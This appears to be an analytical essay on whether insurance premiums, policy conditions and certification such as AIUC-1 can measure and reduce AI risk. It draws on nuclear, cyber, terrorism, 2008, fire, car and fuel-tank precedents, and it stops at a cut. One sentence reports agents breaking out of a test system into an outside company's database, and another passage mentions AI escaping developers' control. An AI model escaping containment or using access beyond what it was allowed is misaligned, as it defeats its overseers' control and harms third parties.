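Inspections can help insurers judge how risky a site is. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers to inspect plants regularly, and model the causes of accidents because they have few claims to learn from. Insurers can add a surcharge to a site's premium based on the engineers' rating. Trout's 2025 article, citing Gudgel's dissertation *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), reports that these surcharges correlate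 with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

This is the best evidence among Trout's cases that a buyer's premium followed the buyer's safety. But some of the agreement may come from shared information. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers do their own inspections but maintain "open communication" with the NRC and the industry body to avoid duplicating work.

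Nuclear insurers also had an easier job than AI insurers will have with most customers. In 1981 they had about 70 operating reactors to inspect, and a regulator was already inspecting them. AI insurers could probably examine a handful of frontier developers in similar depth, but not thousands of small vendors whose products change every month.

### Cyber insurers' profits

Cyber insurance is closer to AI insurance because it has many customers and its risks change quickly. In 2017 two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread through companies' computers around the world. Trout puts the insured losses at $60 million for WannaCry and $3 billion for NotPetya. Yet the cyber insurance industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Even among insurers that sold the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% paid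 out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017.

Trout concludes that insurers had successfully allowed for attacks of this kind. The low loss ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, by Trout's account, and a ratio below 40% suggests that they are charging too much. A premium that is too high would mislead customers about the size of the risk, just as one that is too low would.

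The cyber figures also leave out much of the damage. Claims of $3 billion could fit within a 32.4% loss ratio only if premiums exceeded $9 billion, far more than American insurers collected for cyber cover at the time. Companies claimed much of their NotPetya losses under other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Property insurers had set no separate price for this silent cover, so NotPetya was partly a pricing failure, but in a different branch of insurance from the one Trout examines.

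Cyber insurers also protected themselves with what Trout calls "careful policy terms", including exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. They have not yet faced an extreme catastrophe. One 2023 estimate in Trout's collection puts American insured losses from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe at $30 billion, ten times the loss from NotPetya.

Insurers' next large surprise was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers failed to anticipate a huge rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic for the high loss ratios of 2020 and 2021, because attackers exploited people's fear and companies sent their staff home before their security departments were ready. Trout adds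 that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels.

The pandemic probably added to the rise but cannot have started it, because the rise began in 2019. The later recovery does not show that the original prices were right. An insurer that doubles its premiums while claims stay the same will see its loss ratio fall from 70% to 35%, even if its forecasts are no better. Cyber insurers recovered because they could change their prices every year and because their losses, though heavy, did not bankrupt them. An insurer that underestimates an AI catastrophe may go bankrupt before it can correct its prices.

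### Do cyber premiums reward security?

Schwarcz and Wolff focus mainly on individual prices. Cyber insurers usually assess applicants with a long questionnaire. They may ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company can truthfully answer yes even if it has set the system up badly. Underwriters who cannot see the difference base most premiums on the customer's revenue and industry. Insurers could check more thoroughly, but customers and brokers dislike intrusive assessments and can take their business elsewhere.

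Suppose two retailers with the same sales each pay $60,000 for the same cyber policy. One of them spends $20,000 a year on better security, which reduces its expected claims from $40,000 to $10,000. The spending saves more than it costs, but the premium remains $60,000. The insurer keeps the $30,000 saving, while the retailer gets only some protection against losses that the policy does not cover. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that companies have little incentive to make such investments.

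Some researchers trace much of insurers' difficulty in pricing cyber risk to missing data. State laws required American companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so early cyber policies covered little besides those breaches. Insurers later built their own claims records, but these often do not show which safeguards a company had when it was attacked, partly because insurers' lawyers discourage written findings. As a result, insurers demand safeguards without good evidence about which ones work best.

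Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to price than cyber risk. Companies need not report most AI incidents, and the victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malicious code. But they think insurers may be able to build reliable models of visible and fairly frequent accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports now. In their view, regulators wasted two decades by assuming that cyber insurers would collect the data themselves.

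Trout accepts much of this, and concedes that good results for the whole cyber market are weak evidence that individual premiums are accurate. But Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because nearly all the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. An insurer owned by those companies might be able to use it. Trout also points out that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, whatever premium they charge.

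Trout also argues that even a premium based on revenue could restrain AI companies that competition has pushed into deploying their products too widely and too fast, because the premium rises as the business grows. This works only if revenue is a good measure of the dangerous activity. It may be for a vendor whose agent handles more conversations as sales increase, but it is a poor measure for a frontier developer, whose most dangerous system may be an unreleased model that earns nothing. That developer could pay a higher premium for selling an old, harmless model than for training a new, dangerous one.

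Cyber insurers may now be getting better at judging individual customers. According to Trout's January 2026 essay, they have begun to scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and now agree on certain safeguards that every customer must have. To know if this has fixed their pricing, we would need data on whether customers with good scan results pay less and later make fewer claims.

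### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, so the owner of a Manhattan skyscraper paid no more for terrorism cover than the owner of a Nebraska warehouse. They kept doing this even after earlier attacks caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, making it the most expensive event in insurance history at the time.

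Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging much more for it. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The price rose by more than the danger did, because insurers had lost a great deal of capital and had suddenly noticed a risk they had previously covered for free. It is impossible to tell from the new price how much of the increase came from each. Companies have since developed models of terrorism risk, which underwriters consider very uncertain but better than nothing, and there is some evidence that premiums now differ between industries.

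Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. They had long used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic might cause, and European regulators required them to hold capital for one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

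The life insurers' success is limited evidence that they priced risk well. COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old, and a pandemic that killed the same number of people, but of working age, would have been a harder test for companies that insure breadwinners. The insurers' results also cover only total claims, so they do not show whether each customer paid the right premium.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

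Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk competently when they recognise it, even if they are very unsure how large it is, and fail badly when they have not thought of it. Insurers had recognised the risks of core damage in nuclear reactors and deaths in a pandemic, but had not thought of attacks on the scale of September 2001 or the effect of lockdowns on businesses. Trout fairly adds that governments and other businesses failed to foresee these too.

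If insurers do badly mainly because they overlook risks, regulators could help by making them work through detailed disaster scenarios, as the US government's terrorism insurance programme already does. An insurer that has worked through a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails is less likely to cover such a failure unintentionally.

The rule is hard to test as a prediction, though, because we usually learn which risks insurers had overlooked only after they lose money. Insurers knew before 2001 that terrorists attacked buildings, since they had paid for earlier attacks. Those that thought they had excluded pandemics from business policies had evidently recognised the risk but worded the policies badly. Cyber insurers knew about ransomware but were still surprised by how much of it there was. One can always explain such losses by saying that insurers recognised the danger but not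 its scale or how it would reach them, but no loss could disprove the rule if every failure counts as an unrecognised risk.

AI disasters could fall into either group. Researchers and companies have warned publicly that AI systems could help terrorists make biological weapons or could escape their developers' control, so insurers have almost certainly heard of these dangers. But they may still miss the particular way a danger leads to claims, as they did with lockdowns, and their premiums could then be badly wrong.

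### Mortgage securities in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a difficult case for Trout's rule, because mortgage default was a familiar risk with decades of data. Banks had bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. The official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's did not have to compensate investors who lost money on them, the weakness Kvist wants AIUC to avoid.

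The insurer AIG did have its own money at stake. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts under which AIG received a regular fee and promised to cover the buyer's losses if certain securities failed. By 2007 it had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. In August 2007 the head of the unit told investors he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar on the swaps. As the securities fell in value, AIG had to give the buyers cash as collateral and began to run out of money. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

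These swaps were not legally insurance, so AIG did not have to hold the capital that regulators would have required of an insurer. Larger reserves would have made the unit's promises safer. But Ambac and MBIA, which were regulated bond insurers, also guaranteed mortgage securities and also suffered enormous losses.

AIG sold protection too cheaply even though it was risking its own money, partly because the people who set the price did not bear most of the loss. The unit's staff received a share of its yearly profits, and an underpriced policy looks profitable until disaster comes. AIG also relied on the same history of rising house prices as the rating agencies, so its low prices were not independent evidence that their ratings were right, although a bank buying the protection might have treated them as such. AIG stopped selling new protection on securities full of risky mortgages around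 the start of 2006, but it kept the contracts it had already sold.

Under its planned arrangement, AIUC's pay would be tied to the policies' profits, so it would have more to lose from a bad certificate than Moody's had from a bad rating. But other insurers would pay the claims, so AIUC would be closer to the position of AIG's staff than to that of AIG's shareholders. Those insurers have good reason to check AIUC's estimates with their own tests. If they simply accept its certificates, their premiums won't provide an independent estimate of the risk, even though their money is at stake.

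## How a premium can change what AI developers do

Even a perfectly accurate premium improves safety only if it leads a developer to take a precaution it would otherwise have skipped. A developer that cares only about money will pay for a safeguard if it costs less than it saves in premiums and in losses the developer expects to bear itself. These combined savings can be much smaller than the safeguard's benefit to everyone else.

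### A safeguard that costs $300 million

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the law makes the developer liable for all of it. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But the developer is worth only $10 billion, including the future profits its owners expect, and they cannot lose more than that. Halving a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is worth $50 million a year to them, so they don't buy the safeguard.

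Now suppose the developer has $2 billion of liability cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected insured loss. The premium is $20 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The accident would still bankrupt the developer, so the safeguard is worth the original $50 million plus the $10 million saved on the premium. Each further billion of cover adds $5 million, so the safeguard pays for itself only once the cover reaches $50 billion.

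| | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|
| Society | $500 million |
| Developer without insurance | $50 million |
| Developer with $2 billion of cover | $60 million |
| Developer with $20 billion of cover | $150 million |
| Developer with $50 billion of cover | $300 million |

Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer's own worth and its cover add up to at least $60 billion. Insurance can therefore change the decision only for developers worth between $40 billion and $60 billion. Those worth more would buy the safeguard without insurance, and those worth less would refuse it even with $20 billion of cover.

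The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed companies in this position in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". A judgment-proof company has too little reason to be careful and too little reason to buy insurance. If the developer in the example bought a policy, it would pay $20 million a year, the proceeds would all go to the victims, and its owners would still lose everything. The developer will buy the policy only if a customer, a lender or the law requires it.

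Trout mentions a complication that the economist Randolph Beard pointed out. A company can't lose in bankruptcy what it has already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper for a company with few assets. In the example, spending $300 million leaves the owners with $9.7 billion to lose, which raises the safeguard's value to them from $50 million to $51.5 million. The effect is small because the accident is so unlikely.

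Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem in frontier AI and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would not have bankrupted any of them, though it plausibly would have bankrupted several start-ups. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could feasibly cover that much. A $1 trillion accident could exhaust even the largest companies' net assets, but insurers couldn't pay for it either. Insurance can therefore do little about judgment-proofness at the biggest companies, because their net assets exceed what insurers could cover.

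### Moral hazard against insurers' efforts

Insurance can make a developer less careful about accidents that it could afford to pay for. Suppose the same developer also faces a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion accident, which a $10 million safeguard would halve. Without insurance, the safeguard reduces its expected losses by $25 million a year, so the developer buys it. If the developer then insures the whole $5 billion at a premium that is the same with or without the safeguard, the safeguard no longer saves it any money, and it stops paying for the safeguard.

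The insurer can restore the incentive by taking $25 million off the premium of a developer that has the safeguard. If it can't check for the safeguard, it can make the developer pay the first $3 billion of any loss. The safeguard is then worth $15 million to the developer, which is enough to justify adding it.

Trout's model starts with the care a company would take if it understood its risks, could pay for all the harm it caused and faced courts that worked properly. In reality, several distortions usually push care below that level. Once the company buys insurance, moral hazard lowers care further, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses raise it. Insurance reduces harm if those efforts raise care more than moral hazard lowers it.

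A company that can pay its own damages and knows its own risks already has reason to take the right amount of care, so an accurate premium adds nothing to its incentives. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion faces the $100 billion accident. Without insurance, the $300 million safeguard saves it $500 million a year in expected losses. With $2 billion of accurately priced cover, the safeguard saves it $10 million in premium and $490 million in expected losses above the limit, which is the same total.

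The premium can help if the developer underestimates its risks. If it thinks the chance of the accident is 0.1% instead of 1%, the safeguard seems to be worth only $50 million. Now suppose the developer has $20 billion of cover from an insurer that knows the true figure. The safeguard takes $100 million off the premium and seems to save another $40 million in uninsured losses. The total of $140 million is nearly three times as much, but still less than the safeguard costs. However, a developer this confident would not willingly pay $200 million for cover that it thinks is worth $20 million. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among AI start-ups, and recognises that overconfident people buy too little insurance.

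Competition can also lead companies to spend too little on safety. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because it earns too little or because it causes an accident. If low earnings are the greater danger, the company spends even less on safety than its limited assets alone would lead it to spend. AI start-ups that must keep growing to keep their investors are probably in this position. An insurer has no stake in which of its customers outcompetes the others, so it may insist on precautions that each of them would be tempted to skip.

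Insurers may also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a $300 million project would reduce expected losses by $100 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five could reduce its expected losses by $500 million. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, no insurer would pay for the project alone either. Trout acknowledges that insurers seldom cooperate on such research.

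The evidence on whether insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard is mixed. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. In a more recent American study, safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer once monitored. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it sometimes increases small, frequent releases but reduces serious ones.

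Trout expects insurance to improve safety most when a rare disaster harms people who are not the company's customers, because they can't take their business elsewhere. If a product often harms its buyers, they can complain or switch to a competitor, so the company already has a reason to improve it.

This conclusion is awkward for AIUC, where Trout works. AIUC has started with the risk that agents leak their customers' data or give bad advice, and by Trout's own analysis, insurers have the least to add there. The best reply is that buyers often can't judge an agent's safety themselves, and Trout thinks insurers can help with that.

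### How carefully a company acts and how much it does

A company can reduce harm by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. An AI vendor can test its agent more thoroughly or give it fewer tasks, just as a driver can drive more attentively or drive fewer miles.

Suppose an agent does an average of 5 cents of harm per task. If the insurer charges 5 cents per task, the vendor has a reason to stop using the agent for tasks that earn it less than that. A fixed yearly premium doesn't give it that reason, because an extra task adds nothing to the premium. But if every vendor pays 5 cents per task, a vendor that reduces its agent's harm to 2 cents still pays the same premium. To reward vendors for making their agents safer, the insurer must find out how much harm each vendor's agent is likely to do.

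Frontier developers also take risks before a product goes on sale. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test system and into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To discourage dangerous testing, an insurer would need to base the premium on something more closely related to the danger than sales, such as the number of hours that powerful agents run in systems from which they could reach the internet.

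### Liability behind the premium

A liability insurer has no reason to reward a developer for preventing harm the developer would never have to pay for. Suppose victims of the $100 billion accident had only an even chance of winning in court. The $300 million safeguard would then reduce expected damages by at most $250 million a year, however rich the developer was. No developer would buy it to save money, and requiring more insurance wouldn't change that.

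In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have removed much of this liability. Fortune (2026) reported that it would protect frontier developers from liability even if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This included cases where AI helped someone make or use biological or nuclear weapons. If the bill protected a developer from every claim over the $100 billion accident, its insurer would charge nothing for that risk and offer no discount for preventing it. The developer would then have more reason to prevent a $900 million accident, which is below the bill's damage threshold, than a $100 billion one.

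Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". But both companies endorsed a different Illinois law, which requires outside safety audits of AI models, before the legislature passed it in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Audits can help an insurer see how careful a developer is, but they don't make the developer pay for harm.

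The dispute reached Washington in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A few days later, he said in a television interview that AI labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". That is Bessent's account of what the labs wanted. Pringle says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government help to make safety standards legally binding, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants governments to put guardrails around the technology.

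A company could want binding standards and still accept full liability. But a law could also protect any developer that met the standards from liability. The developer's insurer would then have good reason to check compliance, but little reason to reward safety measures beyond the standards.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies a central disagreement over whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The choice affects how many tasks companies have their agents do, as well as how careful the companies are. Suppose the vendor whose agent does 5 cents of harm per task has taken every reasonable precaution. If it is liable only for carelessness, it can double the number of tasks without owing anything for the extra accidents. If it is liable for all harm, each extra task adds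 5 cents to its expected damages, and an insurer that counts tasks will charge for them.

Some members of Congress want to extend liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Civil liability would do more than criminal liability to make premiums reflect harm, since insurance generally can't pay for criminal punishment.

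Companies can also accept liability by contract. Trout and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months because customers had come to expect them. Microsoft was rich enough to make this promise without an insurer, but smaller vendors bought insurance to make theirs believable. Contracts like these protect customers, who can bargain for them, but not other people the product harms.

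Liability can also lead insurers to prevent lawsuits instead of harm. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's research on insurance against employees' claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did little to make workplaces fairer. Liability without proof of fault can reduce this temptation, and Trout gives workers' compensation as an example. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

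The decline that Trout cites is weaker evidence than it seems. It began years after the laws passed, so it doesn't show whether injuries fell from before the laws to after them. Newer machinery and stronger unions could also have made factories safer in those two decades. To separate these causes, we would need to compare states that adopted the laws early with similar states that adopted them late.

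### Conditions instead of discounts

An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Cyber insurers now generally require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection software, which watches a company's computers for signs of an attack.

An insurer can get vendors to adopt a safeguard by making it a condition of cover, even when a discount wouldn't persuade them. Suppose an insurer thinks a $30,000 safeguard would prevent about $40,000 of claims a year at a typical vendor. It can't measure the effect at each vendor, so it offers a cautious discount of $10,000, and vendors decide the safeguard isn't worth buying. If the insurer instead requires the safeguard, a vendor will compare the $30,000 with everything it would lose by being uninsured, perhaps including a $500,000 contract with a hospital.

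However, a company gains nothing by exceeding the requirement, and one that doesn't need insurance can ignore it. A company may also misreport what it does. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. According to Travelers, the manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems but used it only for its firewall. Travelers investigated only after a ransomware attack.

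Threatening to refuse a claim does not deter a developer worth $10 billion from causing a $100 billion accident. The developer's owners would lose their entire stake whether or not the insurer paid, so a refusal would hurt only the victims. To influence the developer, the insurer has to check its safeguards before an accident and be willing to withdraw cover.

AIUC-1 influences vendors mainly by making insurance conditional on earning its certificate. The tests are quarterly, so they can reveal a dropped safeguard long before the policy comes up for renewal. ElevenLabs, one of AIUC's best-known customers, makes artificial voices and voice agents, and it insured its agents through AIUC.

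That policy shows that a vendor will submit to tests to get cover, but not that the prospect of insurance made its agents safer. ElevenLabs sells to large companies that might have demanded similar tests anyway. Kvist's figure of a 90% fall in successful attacks doesn't isolate the effect of insurance either, because a vendor that paid for ordinary red-teaming would presumably also fix the faults it found. A better test would compare certified and uncertified vendors of similar products, using attacks that none of them had prepared for. It would also help to know which safeguards the certified vendors added only because AIUC required them.

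### Fire, electricity, cars and fuel tanks

AIUC's founders rely heavily on older industries to show that insurers can make companies safer. Trout and colleagues credit Franklin's insurer, the Philadelphia Contributionship, with encouraging brick houses, spreading fire-prevention practices and improving firefighters' equipment. The insurer had a motive that individual owners lacked, because a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all of them.

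But Franklin founded a volunteer fire brigade, the Union Fire Company, in 1736, sixteen years before the insurer, so better firefighting began without insurance. Owners also had their own reason to build in brick, since a fire could kill their families. To measure the insurer's effect, we would need to know whether insured brick houses burned less often than uninsured brick houses nearby.

Competition limits what an insurer can demand. In 1781 the Contributionship stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival company that covered them for an extra charge. Owners could then either cut down their trees or pay more, which may have been better than the ban if the charge matched the added risk.

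Electrical testing is a closer precedent for AIUC-1. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electrical equipment in the buildings they covered. It tested products and certified those that passed. The example shows that insurers can build a lasting testing organisation, but Trout and colleagues give no figures for electrical fires before and after, so it doesn't show how many fires the testing prevented. Engineers were also improving the equipment and cities were writing wiring rules into law, so any fall in fires couldn't be credited to testing alone.

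Trout and colleagues say the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959, contributed to a 90% fall in traffic deaths per mile over the twentieth century. In a 1999 review, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the rate at 18 deaths per 100 million miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. But the rate had already fallen to about 5 by 1960, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came before the institute could have had much effect. Better roads, better medical care, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving all contributed to the century's decline.

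The institute began publishing crash-test ratings only in 1995, whereas the federal government had published its own since the late 1970s. The institute's ratings may still have saved many lives by giving carmakers a reason to improve designs that did badly. Trout cites a 2022 study by Matthew Brumbelow, a researcher at the institute, who found that its headlight ratings were correlated with nighttime crash rates. This suggests the ratings reflect real differences in safety, although careful drivers may also be more likely to choose cars with good headlights.

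Insurers probably had a larger effect on cars by lobbying the government to require airbags. In 1983 they also won a Supreme Court case against the government's decision to drop a rule that would have led carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The lobbying and the ruling helped produce a legal requirement that applied to every manufacturer, including those that would never have responded to a rating.

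In the electrical and car examples, the insurers' customers were building owners and drivers, and manufacturers changed their products to satisfy those customers or the law, not mainly to lower their own premiums. The closest equivalent in AI would be if insurers required the hospitals and banks they cover to use certified AI agents. That could put pressure even on frontier developers that carry no insurance, provided that the hospitals and banks could choose a safer model.

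The best evidence that premiums themselves can change behaviour comes from insurance for fuel tanks. American petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into drinking water, and federal rules require the owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds to cover this cost, but the funds did not charge more for riskier tanks. In the 1990s Michigan closed its fund, and owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. "Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort", a 2011 article by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, found that the change made leaks more than 20% less frequent, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked.

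Other causes could explain part of the fall. A federal deadline in 1998 forced owners across the country to upgrade or close old tanks, so the finding depends on comparing Michigan with states that faced the same deadline but kept their funds. Owners might also report fewer of their leaks to a private insurer that could raise their premiums. Because tank owners had financial protection before and after the change, the study shows that risk-based premiums work better than flat charges but doesn't test whether having insurance is better than having none.

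Tank leaks were frequent, moderate losses, although Trout counts them among the catastrophic pollution risks that insurance reduces. Yin and colleagues estimated that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Insurers could judge much of the risk from a tank's age and construction. Premiums may work the same way for a vendor's customer-service agent, if test results predict its failures as well as a tank's age predicts leaks. But for a frontier model that might cause a $100 billion accident, insurers have neither thousands of past accidents to learn from nor any feature as easy to check as a tank's age.

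## Whether rewarding safety also speeds progress

A premium that makes developers more careful could also make them slower, since testing takes time and money. Kvist expects the opposite, but "fast" progress can mean that AI models become more capable quickly, that businesses adopt them quickly, or that no accident halts the field. These don't always happen together. A bank that starts to trust a two-year-old model speeds adoption without making AI more capable. A field that advances a little more slowly each year may still be further ahead in twenty years if it avoids a ten-year ban.

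Kvist's remark that banks and hospitals want someone to vouch for AI agents is about adoption, and his warning about Three Mile Island is about avoiding a halt. Only his example of reinforcement learning from human feedback relates to how quickly models become more capable, and even that example is mostly about making them useful.

### Safety work that pays for itself

A technique for controlling models helped produce ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. According to Jia and colleagues, this growth led to a surge of venture capital and stronger competition among developers. The technique therefore sped up adoption, and the money that followed probably sped up research too.

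But developers used it without encouragement from insurers. Trout points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and expects fierce competition to make companies spend a good deal on preventing many types of accident. But Trout thinks frontier developers neglect research on rare catastrophes, which does little to improve this year's product. If so, companies would pay anyway for the safety work that most clearly speeds progress. Insurers would make more difference by rewarding catastrophe research, but that research is less likely to bring in customers.

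### Whether businesses are waiting for insurance

More than 90% of the 600 people in the survey by Jia and colleagues said their companies needed insurance against AI risks. Over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for policies that explicitly covered those risks. Demand was strongest among medium and large companies, and in technology and finance.

An association of insurers published the survey, and respondents who said they would accept a higher premium didn't have to pay it. More importantly, a company can want insurance and still use AI without it. Many of these companies already used generative AI, and demand for cover was higher in regions where more of them did. The main obstacles they reported were a shortage of skilled staff, poor data and resistance inside the company. Insurance might ease a legal department's concerns, but it can't fix the staff shortage or the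 poor data.

CSIS makes the strongest case that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption. It argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and cites Iranian oil as an example. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

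No such rule applies to most uses of AI. A vendor may need insurance to sell an agent to a hospital, because large customers often require it from suppliers, but a company can use AI to summarize its own meetings without anyone's permission. A lack of insurance should therefore slow some sales to large organizations much more than it slows everyday use.

Generative AI has spread without much dedicated cover. In a McKinsey survey that Jia and colleagues cite, 33% of organizations used it in at least one part of their business in 2023, 65% in early 2024 and 71% in 2025. This doesn't refute CSIS, which says that most businesses' existing policies are generally thought to cover AI, so these companies may have felt safe because they had silent cover. The survey would also count a company whose marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot, whereas Kvist is talking about agents that act on their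 own in banks and hospitals.

Insurers' new exclusions will provide a better test. If companies that lose AI cover at renewal cut back their use of AI, and similar companies that keep their cover do not, CSIS was right.

China's government treats insurance more openly as a way to speed up technology. CSIS reports that the government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available, affordable and effective. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) describes a broader policy from March, when four government bodies set out 20 measures for insuring science and technology. The State Council of China says such insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025, with premiums up 44% in a year. It also says the guidelines call for better risk-sharing in major technological breakthroughs.

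Sharing risk can speed innovation because innovators no longer bear all their losses. This is a different mechanism from Kvist's. If officials kept premiums low for safe and dangerous projects alike, companies would move faster but would have no extra reason to be careful.

### What happened to American reactors

Kvist's warning that a bad accident could stop AI relies on the history of nuclear power, but the American nuclear industry was already in deep trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident, reported that orders for new reactors had fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978. The American Physical Society notes that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

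*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, found that about 40% of all cancelled American reactors were abandoned before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gave the same figure for cancellations between 1960 and 2010. Chernobyl can't explain the collapse of American orders either, because it happened in 1986, eight years after the last order.

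Utilities had mostly stopped needing the reactors. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3%. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37, though regulation was never the only reason.

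The accident still hurt the industry. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months, and GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the accident solidified public opposition and brought closer scrutiny. It may also have prevented a later recovery, an effect that wouldn't appear in cancellation figures. Koomey accepts that nobody will ever know exactly how much of the decline the accident caused, but judges that the other causes together mattered more.

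Another part of this history supports Kvist better. Koomey says the industry rushed to build larger reactors before it had learned enough from the early ones, and started construction on many with as little as 10% of the design complete. This made them more vulnerable to rising costs, so haste slowed the industry even without a famous accident.

The accident didn't stop nuclear power everywhere. A year later, France had 15 reactors running and another 31 under construction. An American backlash against AI could likewise leave developers in other countries free to continue, so avoiding one might matter more for American companies than for the overall progress of AI.

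Caution can still speed progress if a halt in development is likely enough and long enough. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that would stop AI development for ten years, and a set of safeguards would halve that chance but slow development by 5%. For each year of work, developers would lose 0.05 years of progress to the safeguards but avoid an average of 0.1 years of halt, so progress would be faster overall. If the halt would last only two years, they would avoid an average of 0.02 years, and the safeguards would slow progress overall.

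An insurance premium would reflect little of this benefit. After Three Mile Island, a liability policy would not have paid other companies for reactors they could no longer build. If one AI company's accident led to a ban on every company's products, its insurer would pay the victims but not its rivals for their lost sales. A discount based on expected claims therefore gives a developer almost no reason to protect the industry's reputation. An insurer that covered most of the industry might care more, since it would lose future business if the products were banned.

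### When an accurate premium slows development

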